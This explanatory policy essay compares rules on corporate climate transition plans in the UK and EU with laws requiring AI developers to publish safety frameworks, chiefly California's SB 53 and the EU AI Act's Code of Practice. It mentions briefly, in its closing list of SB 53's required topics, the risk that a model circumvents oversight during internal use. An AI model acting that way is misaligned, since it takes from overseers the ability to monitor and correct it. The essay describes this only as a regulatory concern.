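# Climate transition plan disclosure rules as a model for laws requiring AI safety frameworks

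## Self-written company plans and the laws that now govern them

A climate transition plan is a company's own statement of its targets, actions and resources for moving to a lower-carbon economy. A safety framework is an AI developer's own statement of how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack autonomously. Both began as voluntary promises. Legislators and standard-setters in the United Kingdom, the European Union and several US states have since written rules on which companies need such a document, what it must cover, who may read it, and what happens when the company departs from it. The climate rules are older, and the EU has already repealed one of them, so drafters of AI laws have a record to learn from.

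Unilever, the consumer-goods company, published an updated Climate Transition Action Plan in 2024. The plan sets a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions from the company's own operations by 100% from 2015 levels by 2030. The planned measures include renewable electricity and heat for its factories and a programme to get high-emitting suppliers to cut their emissions.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied its commitments to conditions instead of dates. It sorted models into levels according to what they could do, and Anthropic committed to stronger security and stricter deployment controls if tests showed that a model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Such a trigger is called a capability threshold, meaning a level of model ability, set in a safety framework, at which stronger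 safeguards are due. Anyone can compare Unilever's emissions with its target in 2030, but models may not reach a capability threshold for years, and whether the stronger safeguards then take effect depends on the company's tests detecting that a model has reached it.

### How the promises began

Net-zero pledges multiplied after the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5 °C. In such a pledge, which can be a single sentence, a company promises that by some year, often 2050, it will put no more greenhouse gas into the air than it takes out.

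Investors wanted information about how climate change and climate policy might reduce company profits. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, through which the financial authorities of the G20 countries coordinate, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) to work out what companies should report. Its 2017 recommendations covered governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. They were voluntary and concerned only reporting, so a company could follow all of them while its emissions rose.

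The UK Treasury launched the Transition Plan Taskforce in April 2022 to settle what a good climate transition plan should contain, and the Taskforce published its final Disclosure Framework in October 2023. The framework never had legal force. The IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting standards that listed companies in most countries use, is now responsible for it. Many British companies had started planning without any legal duty to do so. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Transition plan requirements consultation* (2025) cites a figure from the environmental data non-profit CDP that over 70% of the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London exchange, were doing "some form" of transition planning in 2023. "Some form" is a loose category, and the figure doesn't show how many of those plans were funded.

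AI developers went through the same process in under a year. OpenAI followed Anthropic with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments had brokered. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, however, and neither government could enforce them.

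### What legislators found wanting

The large developers already had safety frameworks when Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. In the findings at the head of the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, the legislature credits the major developers with making frameworks an industry best practice, but finds that not all of them report in a way that is "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* accordingly describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn "years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability".

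Any document a company writes about itself has the weaknesses behind that finding. The first is that the company sets its own test. An oil company can set a target for emissions from its refineries and offices but leave out the fuel it sells, which accounts for most of the carbon. An AI developer decides which abilities count as dangerous, designs the tests for them, runs the tests on its own model and judges the result. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member who wrote a 2026 law on AI auditors, told reporters that the public cannot expect industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

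The company also chooses the wording of its plan. If it says it will "seek to align" its investments with a climate goal, or will apply safeguards "where appropriate", nobody can show that it broke the commitment. A company that regrets a firmer commitment in a voluntary plan can replace the plan on its website with a weaker one without notice, and outsiders will only know if somebody kept a copy.

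*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains why legislators did not write AI companies' plans themselves. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Companies also hold much of the technical expertise. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and relies on public bodies to verify their claims. Researchers convened by Newsom proposed this "trust but verify" principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), after he vetoed a stricter bill. In climate policy, the obstacle is the variety of companies more than the speed of change. A cement maker, a bank and an airline would decarbonise in very different ways, and the Taskforce ended up with separate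 summaries for 30 sectors.

California's SB 53 so far relies more on trusting companies than on checking them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objected that the act holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check them, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. The advocacy group is right that the act contains no routine inspection. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models that they use internally, by default every three months, but they write those summaries themselves.

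### Disclosure duties and conduct duties

When a legislature lets companies write their own plans, it can impose two kinds of duty on them. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report information, whatever it decides to do. A conduct duty requires a company to act, for example by adopting a plan or carrying it out.

An airline's transition plan might include replacing a quarter of its fleet with more efficient aircraft by 2030. If the airline then cancels the order, a duty to disclose requires only that it report the change truthfully. Investors may sell their shares, but the cancellation is legal. Under a duty to carry out the plan, the cancellation may itself be a breach. Similarly, an AI developer might commit in its safety framework to have outside testers examine every new model before release, then release one without them. If the developer only has a duty to disclose,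 it must not hide the omission, but if it has a duty to comply with its framework, the release is unlawful, even though legislators wrote no rule about outside testers.

The UK government's consultation of June 2025 covered several positions between the two. The government had come to office promising to make large companies and financial institutions "develop and implement" credible plans in line with the 1.5 °C goal. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero sought views on each part of that promise separately. Its first option would only require a company without a published plan to explain why it had none. This is a version of comply or explain, a rule that lets a company omit a disclosure if it says so and gives its reasons. A company could satisfy it every year without ever planning anything. The second option would require companies to develop a plan as well as disclose it, and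 so would regulate some conduct too. The department also asked whether the law should compel companies to implement their plans, and whether the plans should have to align with net zero by 2050.

Under IFRS S2, the international standard for climate reporting, a company that has a transition plan must disclose information about it, according to the IFRS Foundation's guidance. IFRS S2 does not require a company without a plan to make one. The EU went further in 2024 with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which would have required very large companies to adopt a transition plan and put it into effect. The EU repealed that requirement in February 2026, before it began to apply.

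SB 53 imposes both kinds of duty in one sentence. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, which the act calls a "frontier AI framework". Of these duties, only publishing is about disclosure. A large frontier developer is a developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

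Much of SB 53 concerns transparency, but its requirements that developers "implement" and "comply with" their safety frameworks also regulate conduct. Neither IFRS S2 nor the EU's climate reporting standard imposes similar duties for transition plans. Commentators tend to treat the act as a transparency law, in line with its title. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, describes its demands on developers as "disclosure and transparency obligations". The act's history fits that description. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to put safety protocols and a full shutdown capability in place before they began to train a model, and to undergo annual independent audits. SB 53 contains none of these requirements.

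Although the law makes a company's framework binding, the company writes most of the content, so a developer that promises little has little to comply with. SB 53 requires every framework to address ten topics, but a developer need only describe its own approach to each. Companies that make more specific commitments are therefore bound more tightly, and their lawyers will probably advise them to be vague.

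The EU AI Act covers safety frameworks less directly. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the act treats as carrying systemic risk, to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) describes how a provider can do this and requires a written safety framework. Signing the Code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but the act binds providers whether or not they sign. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the act's duties on transparency and copyright.

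### The instruments in December 2026

The table shows the status of each instrument. UK SRS S2 is the British version of IFRS S2. ESRS E1 is the climate standard for companies reporting under the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive. Omnibus I is the EU directive of February 2026 that cut back EU law on both sustainability reporting and due diligence.

| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Covered companies | Binding? | Status |
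|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition Plan Taskforce framework | UK in origin, now international | Any company that chooses to use it | No, it is guidance | IFRS Foundation keeps it available |
| IFRS S2 | International | Companies that report under it, by choice or under national law | Only where national law makes it so; no duty to have a plan | In effect for reporting years from January 2024 |
| UK SRS S2 | UK | Companies that a statute or regulator names; others by choice | Not on its own | Drafts in June 2025, final text in 2026 |
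| ESRS E1 | EU | Companies with over 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover | Yes, as a disclosure duty | Revised text in the Official Journal since 21 September 2026 |
| Due-diligence directive | EU | Companies with over 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover | Yes, but with no duty to have a transition plan | Omnibus I removed the plan duty; the remaining duties start on 26 July 2029 |
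| SB 53 | California | Large frontier developers, for the safety framework | Yes | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, with the Code | EU | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The act is; the Code is a voluntary route to compliance | Duties on these models since August 2025; Code published in July 2025 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Large developers of frontier models | Yes, once in effect | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
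| SB 315 | Illinois | Developers of frontier models | Yes | A framework on SB 53's pattern, adopted by November 2026 |

The EU dates come from Linklaters' *EU Omnibus Tracker*, which the law firm updated on 6 November 2026. In April 2025, the EU postponed the due-diligence directive by a year under a separate "stop-the-clock" law. Omnibus I then delayed it by another year and removed the duty to have a transition plan.

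New York's entry differs from most descriptions written in 2025 because the bill later changed. The legislature had passed a version that applied to developers with more than $100 million in computing costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the 2026 amendments moved it closer to California's model. The start date comes from Mondaq's April 2026 article, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Ziosi and colleagues treat both the Illinois and New York frameworks as inspired by SB 53.

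SB 53 appears to have come through 2026 without amendment. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 1 January. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a copy of the section on safety frameworks, traces the text to the 2025 act alone, but it dates from May, before the legislative session closed. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists no change to SB 53 among the bills Newsom signed by the 30 September deadline, though the list does not claim to be complete. The best evidence is that in November an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended cutting the time limit for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days, the limit in the original act, to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill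 switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

California did change the law around SB 53. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate who may audit AI systems and on what terms. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that neither law requires a developer to have an audit. Nine days later, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought forward parts of both laws and set up the panel whose recommendations appeared in November.

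No federal statute had displaced any of these state acts by the end of that month. Attempts so far had come through an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), while a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, was still being revised. In California, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", and legislators could introduce bills on the panel's proposals from 7 December.

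## Whether a company must have a plan

No climate rule now in force in the UK or the EU requires a company to have a transition plan, though some require a company without one to say so publicly. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to have a safety framework. The table starts with the rule that requires the least of a company without a plan or framework.

| Rule | Companies covered | What a covered company without a plan or framework must do |
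|---|---|---|
| EU due-diligence directive | Over 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover | Nothing, since Omnibus I removed the plan duty |
| IFRS S2 | Companies that adopt it, or whose national law or regulator applies it | Report its climate risks and any climate targets |
| UK listing rules, from 2027 | Companies in three London listing categories, whatever their size | State that it has published no plan and give its reasons |
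| ESRS E1 (2023 text) | Over 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover | Say whether it will adopt a plan and, if so, when |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Show that it meets the act's risk duties, and write a framework if it relies on the Code |
| SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | Developers of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with annual revenue over $500 million | Write a framework and publish it |

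### Reporting on a plan only if one exists

The IFRS Foundation's *Disclosing information about an entity's climate-related transition* (2025) uses two hypothetical companies to explain the IFRS S2 rule that a company must disclose its transition plan if it has one. Both companies have a strategic goal, meaning an overall objective for moving to a lower-carbon or climate-resilient economy.

The company in Case A has a goal but no formal plan. It must still report how it is pursuing the goal, including the changes it expects in its business model and its efforts to cut emissions. The company in Case B has a formal plan, published or not. It must report the same things, and must also disclose that it has a plan, the key assumptions behind the plan and the outside factors the plan depends on.

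Suppose a steelmaker intends to replace its coal-fired furnaces with hydrogen ones by 2035. With or without a formal plan, it would report the new furnaces and how it expects to pay for them. If it had a formal plan, it would also have to report the plan's assumptions and dependencies, such as an assumed carbon price or the need for a new grid connection. The International Sustainability Standards Board, which wrote IFRS S2, added this requirement because investors need that information to judge whether a plan is credible, according to a passage that the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero quotes. A company that never writes a formal plan therefore avoids little reporting, but it avoids the part that would help an outsider test its goal.

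It can also be hard to tell whether a company has a plan. IFRS S2 defines a transition plan as an aspect of a company's strategy that lays out its "targets, actions or resources" for the transition. On a literal reading, a company with a target and a list of actions already has a plan, even if they are not in one document. The guidance avoids this problem by using the word "formal", which is not in the definition.

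A company without any strategic goal has less to report, but it must still disclose the climate risks and opportunities that could affect its finances, and any targets that it has set or must meet by law.

The UK government issued the final text of UK SRS S2, its version of the standard, in February 2026, but only for voluntary use (Mondaq, *Corporate Reporting*, 2026).

### Explaining why there is no plan

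The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the UK's financial markets, has since applied the standard to listed companies. Its final rules, published on 30 September 2026 in policy statement PS26/19, cover accounting periods that begin on or after 1 January 2027, so the first reports will appear in 2028. The FCA's *UK Listing Rules (Sustainability Reporting Standards Disclosure) Instrument 2026* (2026) requires a company either to report according to UK SRS S2 or to summarise the requirements it has not met, explain why and describe any steps it is taking to meet them. The FCA had proposed making most of the climate disclosures mandatory, but dropped the proposal after objections about the cost to smaller companies.

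Under a separate rule for transition plans, a company must state whether it has published a plan and where readers can find it, or explain why it has not published one, according to Davis Polk's *UK Listed Companies To Report Under New Sustainability Standards From 2027* (2026). The law firm adds that the FCA has made clear the rule only requires disclosure and does not oblige anyone to produce a plan.

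The FCA's rule concerns whether a company has published a transition plan, while UK SRS S2 covers any plan it has, published or not. A company whose board has approved a confidential plan can truthfully report under the FCA's rule that it has published none, and explain why. If it also claims to comply fully with UK SRS S2, it must still disclose material information about that plan, including the assumptions and dependencies. Together the two rules make it hard to keep a plan's existence secret, but a company can still avoid the UK SRS S2 disclosure by explaining why it has not complied.

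At a webinar on 19 October, the FCA confirmed that explanations for omitted UK SRS disclosures should be specific to the company, and that a generic statement that data is unavailable will generally not be enough. Companies without a plan would be wise to hold their reasons to the same standard. Even so, a company could probably give the same honest reason every year, for example that its board does not think a plan is worth the expense. The FCA's previous climate rules required companies to say by when they expected to make a missing disclosure, but the new rules do not require a date.

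Whether the rules apply depends on where a company's shares trade, not on its size. The FCA rejected a size threshold because it would have made the rules more complex and the reports harder to compare. Legal 500's *The UK's New ISSB-based Sustainability Reporting Rules For Listed Companies* (2026) counts about 570 issuers in the five listing categories that must report under the new standards. Of these, foreign companies with a secondary listing in London and issuers of depositary receipts do not have to make the statement on transition plans, which requires a company without a plan to explain why. The rules do not cover investment funds, shell companies, private companies or companies on AIM, London's junior market.

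The EU's climate reporting standard, ESRS E1, requires slightly more. Under the version adopted in 2023, a company without a transition plan must say whether it will adopt one and, if so, when. The company may answer that it does not intend to adopt one, so this too is a disclosure duty. But if it answers "by 2028", investors can hold it to that date. A simplified set of the EU standards applies from 2027, and companies that report under it should check whether the revised ESRS E1 keeps this requirement.

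### The UK government's unanswered consultation

The FCA could have required listed companies to have plans, but in its January 2026 consultation it considered this "not appropriate" while the government was consulting on the question. The FCA's final rule is close to Option 1 in the government's consultation, under which a company without a plan would have to explain why. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero argued that investors could use such explanations when deciding where to invest.

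The FCA's rule is stricter than Option 1 in one respect. It requires a listed company that has not published a plan to give reasons, even if the company reports its climate strategy in full under UK SRS S2. Under Option 1, that company would have nothing to explain.

Only Option 2, which would require companies to develop a plan, would come near the governing party's manifesto pledge. The pledge covered FTSE 100 companies and UK-regulated financial institutions such as banks, insurers and pension funds. Travers Smith (2025), a law firm that advises asset managers, observed that the pledge went further in some respects than the law of any other major economy, and reported that the government was considering a wider group of "economically significant entities", which might include large private companies. In their responses, industry associations argued for flexible rules, warning that a rigid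 mandate could make companies less ambitious. This worry is plausible if companies must also carry out their plans, since a cautious board would then promise only what it was sure to deliver. It is a much weaker objection to Option 2 alone, under which a company could miss its targets without breaking the law.

The consultation closed on 17 September 2025, and the government does not appear to have answered it. In September 2026 it opened a separate consultation on modernising company reports, but Slaughter and May's *Modernising Corporate Reporting* (2026) found that the document did not materially address the pledge and left it to "future communications". Eversheds Sutherland's *Corporate Reporting Consultation Signals Future Sustainability Reporting Direction* (2026) inferred from the same document that the government wants the overlapping rules on climate reporting and transition plans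 to develop coherently, which suggests changes to existing requirements more than new ones. On 5 November, BusinessGreen's *'Now is the time to deliver'* (2026) reported that the Prime Minister was still facing calls to honour a promise of mandatory plans that dates back to COP26, the 2021 Glasgow climate summit. The regulator has deferred to the government, which has not yet decided whether to require plans.

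### The framework SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires any developer above its compute and revenue thresholds to write a framework and publish it on its website. A developer without a framework is not exempt and cannot comply by explaining why it has none.

The compute threshold applies only to foundation models, which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Computing power used for later fine-tuning and other material changes counts towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. The revenue figure covers the preceding calendar year and includes affiliates, so a start-up with little income of its own can qualify if it belongs to a large group.

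A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold is still a "frontier developer" under the act. It does not have to write a framework, but it must notify the state of critical safety incidents and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same $500 million threshold.

One likely reason California could require safety frameworks outright, while the UK has debated requiring transition plans for five years, is that SB 53 affects far fewer companies. Its thresholds cover a handful of developers, most of which had already published frameworks, so the requirement added little to what they were already doing. The FCA was writing rules for hundreds of companies, many of them small and some with no plan at all. SB 53's compute threshold is also a rough proxy for how dangerous a model might be, whereas a stock exchange listing is almost no guide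 to how much carbon a company emits. A climate rule that copied SB 53 would base coverage on emissions and might cover only a few dozen cement makers, steelmakers, airlines and energy companies.

### How the Code leads to a framework

Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not mention safety frameworks, and its duties apply only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it has no revenue test. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

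The requirement to have a framework comes from the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Companies that follow this kind of technical standard are presumed to comply.

The Code's signatories also include Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral AI. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Under Article 55, a provider that does not adhere to the Code or to a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that the provider could do this with a gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code's, and warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. Even without signing, Meta will probably have to explain its safety measures by reference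 to the Code. It's hard to see how a company could do that without a document that amounts to a framework.

The arrangement resembles comply or explain but is stricter. A British company meets its obligation by explaining why it has no transition plan, but an AI provider that explains why it has not followed the Code must still prove that it manages the risks.

### Two companies under the rules

Suppose a manufacturer of industrial pumps is incorporated in the UK and listed in London's main category for commercial companies. It has 6,000 employees and turnover equivalent to €2 billion, and its financial year runs from January to December. It has promised to halve its emissions by 2035 but has never written a formal plan.

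IFRS S2 does not bind the manufacturer directly, but the FCA's rules apply UK SRS S2 to it, starting with its 2027 accounts. If it chooses to comply, it reports how it is pursuing the 2035 target, as in Case A. Otherwise, it must explain why it has not complied. Either way, it must state that it has published no transition plan and give its reasons, but it does not have to write a plan.

The manufacturer exceeds the size thresholds of both EU directives, so both would cover it if it were Dutch. It would then report under ESRS E1, and the due-diligence directive would apply from July 2029, though that directive's duty to have a plan has been repealed. Because the manufacturer is British, EU law reaches it mainly through its business in the EU. The due-diligence directive covers a non-EU company only if its EU turnover exceeds €1.5 billion, which would be three quarters of this company's sales.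 An EU subsidiary with over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover could come under the reporting rules by itself.

The UK pledge might not cover the manufacturer either, because membership of the FTSE 100 depends on market value, and a company with this turnover may or may not be in the index. If the government chose Option 2 and extended it to all economically significant companies, the manufacturer would probably have to write a plan for the first time.

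An AI developer in San Francisco that trained its largest model with 3×10^26 operations and had $700 million in revenue last year would exceed both thresholds in California's SB 53, which are 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. The act would therefore require it to publish a framework and comply with it. The company could not instead explain why it has no framework, for example by saying that its engineers are too busy or that a framework would help its competitors. New York's act would also cover it from 1 January 2027.

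If the developer offers the model in the EU, Article 55 applies too, because the model is at thirty times the EU's threshold. The developer can sign the Code and adopt a framework that meets the Safety and Security chapter, or stay out and show the Commission by other means that it meets the act's duties. Its Californian framework would be useful evidence but would not by itself show that the developer complies, because SB 53 lets the developer describe its own approach, while the Commission has to judge whether that approach is adequate.

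If the developer had earned only $400 million and had no affiliates, SB 53 would not require it to have a framework, but its duties in the EU would not change.

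## The contents the law prescribes

Companies that design their own plans tend to write about whatever they do best. A prescribed structure is a list of topics or data points that a law or standard requires the plan to cover, so companies can't write only about their strengths. Suppose three airlines design their own climate plans, and one writes about cleaner fuel, another about new aircraft and a third about planting trees. A reader can't tell whether the airline with the new aircraft has no plans for fuel or left them out. If all three must state how they will pay for their plans and one does not, investors can see the gap and ask about it.

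A company can sometimes omit a topic without breaking the main climate rules, because they only require material information. Under IFRS S2, that means information that could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of investors and lenders. An airline may leave out a topic because it judges that investors would not care. SB 53 has no such filter, so a large frontier developer must address all ten of its topics. Even when a company addresses a topic, it can fill the heading with sentences that commit it to nothing, making the plan look complete when it isn't. The value of a list therefore depends heavily on what a company must state under each heading.

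### The Taskforce's five elements

The most detailed climate list, the Transition Plan Taskforce's *Disclosure Framework* (2023), is voluntary. It starts from three principles. "Ambition" means that a plan should reflect the urgency of climate change and respond to government commitments such as the Paris Agreement. "Action" means that a company should turn its objectives into concrete steps and commit resources to them. "Accountability" means that it should give named people responsibility for the plan and report on progress every year.

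The Taskforce's idea of ambition is broader than a net-zero target. Its framework recommends that a company consider together how to cut its own emissions, respond to climate risks and opportunities, and help the wider economy decarbonise. This is meant to discourage what the Taskforce calls "paper decarbonisation". For example, a power company that sells a coal plant cuts its own emissions, but the plant may run for just as long under its new owner.

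The three principles lead to five elements, which the Taskforce divided into 19 sub-elements.

| Element | Sub-element | What the company discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 1.1 Strategic ambition | Its objectives, and how far they match outside commitments and scientific pathways |
| Foundations | 1.2 Business model and value chain | The main changes it expects in its business, suppliers and customers, and when |
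| Foundations | 1.3 Key assumptions and external factors | What the plan takes for granted about policy, technology, prices and demand |
| Implementation strategy | 2.1 Business operations | Changes to production, sites, equipment and workforce, with timelines |
| Implementation strategy | 2.2 Products and services | Changes to what it sells |
| Implementation strategy | 2.3 Policies and conditions | Internal rules, for example on energy use or on lending to polluters |
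| Implementation strategy | 2.4 Financial planning | How it will pay for the plan, and the effect on its finances |
| Engagement strategy | 3.1 Value chain | Its work with suppliers and customers, and what it does if they do not change |
| Engagement strategy | 3.2 Industry | Its trade bodies, and how it limits any of their activities that conflict with the plan |
| Engagement strategy | 3.3 Government, public sector, communities and civil society | Its lobbying and other contacts |
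| Metrics and targets | 4.1 Governance, engagement, business and operational | Targets such as energy use per unit of output |
| Metrics and targets | 4.2 Financial | Targets such as low-carbon investment, and any internal carbon price |
| Metrics and targets | 4.3 Greenhouse gases | Emissions in tonnes, and targets for cutting them |
| Metrics and targets | 4.4 Carbon credits | How many credits it buys, of what type, and how far the plan relies on them |
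| Governance | 5.1 Board oversight | Who oversees the plan, and how often they hear about it |
| Governance | 5.2 Management roles | Who delivers the plan, and whether shareholders must approve it |
| Governance | 5.3 Culture | Steps to align values, training and communications with the plan |
| Governance | 5.4 Incentives and pay | How executive pay depends on the plan |
| Governance | 5.5 Skills | Whether staff and directors have the skills the plan needs |

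According to the Transition Plan Taskforce's *Explore the Disclosure Recommendations* (2024), a plan should state the company's ambition in the Foundations element and explain in the other elements how the company will achieve it.

Most recommendations say a company "shall" disclose an item, which means the Taskforce considers it relevant to every good plan, subject to materiality. Others say a company "may" disclose an item. Every detailed item under Culture uses "may", so a company can meet that sub-element with a general statement.

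The recommendations on targets are the most specific. For each target, a company states the metric, the objective, the part of the business it applies to, the period, the starting date and value, and any milestones. It must also say whether the target is absolute (a limit on total emissions) or an intensity target (a limit on emissions per unit of output).

A promise to "halve emissions by 2030" can mean different cuts depending on whether the target is for absolute emissions or emissions intensity. Suppose two cement makers each emitted 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 and both make this promise. The one with an absolute target must get down to 4 million tonnes. The other has an intensity target, and plans to go from 0.8 to 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement while raising its output from 10 to 15 million tonnes. It would still emit 6 million tonnes in 2030, a cut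 of only a quarter.

A company must also say which emissions a target covers. Scope 1 emissions come from the company's own chimneys and vehicles, Scope 2 from generating the power it buys, and Scope 3 from everything else in its value chain, including customers' use of its products. The Taskforce recommends that a company explain why it has left any Scope 3 categories out of its target.

The recommendations on financial effects are looser. A company can omit figures if it cannot separate the plan's effects from other effects, if the estimates would be too uncertain to be useful, or if it lacks the skills to produce them. It must then explain the omission and describe in words how its financial planning takes the plan into account.

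### What IFRS S2 keeps

IFRS S2 contains a shorter list. Most of it is in paragraph 14, which the IFRS Foundation reproduces in its June 2025 guidance. A company must disclose:

- current and expected changes to its business model, including where it puts its resources
- its direct efforts to cut emissions or adapt, such as new production equipment
- its indirect efforts, such as work with customers and suppliers
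- any transition plan it has, with the key assumptions and dependencies
- how it plans to achieve its climate targets
- how it is resourcing all of this, and plans to do so
- its progress on the plans it disclosed in earlier years, in numbers as well as words

Suppose a company assumes in its transition plan that the government will keep a subsidy, and relies on a carbon-removal technology that nobody yet sells at scale. Once the company discloses both, outsiders can track the subsidy and the technology without waiting for the company to admit a problem.

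The last item on the list is progress on plans disclosed in earlier reports. If a steelmaker reports in 2027 that it will order a hydrogen furnace the following year, its next report must cover what happened to the order, provided that the information is material.

Paragraphs 33 to 36 make the Taskforce's record for each target mandatory. They also require a company to state whether a third party has validated the target, explain any revisions, and report its performance against the target. A company with a net target, which counts carbon credits bought from others, must separately disclose its gross target, which excludes them.

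The IFRS Foundation's guidance builds on the Taskforce's material but drops or softens the parts that go beyond reporting to investors. The foundation says it "adjusted" three kinds of content: statements about how a company should run its business, statements specific to one country's policy, and disclosures meant for readers other than investors and lenders. The Taskforce had written that good plans "should prioritise" cutting emissions directly over buying carbon credits. In the guidance, a company "might prioritise" direct cuts. The guidance on governance omits the Culture sub-element. The guidance also treats reporting on a company's contribution to the economy-wide transition as something national authorities could add.

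These edits did not weaken the law, because the guidance leaves the requirements of IFRS S2 unchanged. But they show how much of the Taskforce's list was advice about having a good plan. A company can comply with IFRS S2 by disclosing a poor plan completely and honestly.

IFRS S2 also lets a company spread this information across the governance, strategy and targets parts of its annual report. The Taskforce recommended a separate document in addition to these disclosures, partly so that readers could compare plans more easily. SB 53 goes further than either by requiring a single framework on the developer's website.

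### The EU's ten data points

The 2023 version of ESRS E1 sets out the transition plan as a list of data points in a requirement called E1-1. A company with a plan must disclose:

1. how its emissions targets are compatible with limiting warming to 1.5 °C
2. its main means of cutting emissions, and the key actions it plans
3. the investments and funding that support the plan, in figures
4. the emissions that its existing assets and products lock in, and whether they threaten the targets
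5. any plans to bring its activities into line with the EU taxonomy, the EU's classification of green activities
6. significant investment during the year in coal, oil and gas
7. whether EU rules exclude it from Paris-aligned benchmarks, a type of climate-focused investment index
8. how the plan fits its business strategy and financial planning
9. whether its board and management bodies have approved the plan
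10. its progress in carrying out the plan

Locked-in emissions are those that a company has in effect already committed to. A cement maker that builds a gas-fired kiln with a 25-year life has either fixed part of its emissions for that period or accepted that it may have to close the kiln early. Neither paragraph 14 of IFRS S2 nor any AI law has a data point quite like this. The EU list requires financial figures for the plan itself. Paragraph 14 requires only information about resourcing, but other paragraphs of IFRS S2 require figures, including the amount of capital a company has deployed towards climate risks and opportunities. The ten items do not include assumptions, but the EU's general rules on targets require companies to disclose the significant assumptions behind their targets.

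The simplified ESRS E1 replaces this list for reporting from 2027, which makes reports somewhat harder to compare over time. If an item disappears from a company's report in 2028, readers will have to check whether the company stopped reporting it or the standard stopped requiring it.

Companies that report under several of these lists can use the Taskforce's maps, which link each of its recommendations to IFRS S2 and the 2023 EU standard. The IFRS Foundation still publishes the maps. The Taskforce warned, however, that a company that follows its recommendations does not necessarily meet IFRS S2.

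### The ten topics of SB 53

Section 22757.12(a) of the California code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a safety framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments
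4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
6. revisiting and updating the framework
7. securing unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. setting up internal governance to ensure that all this happens
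10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight

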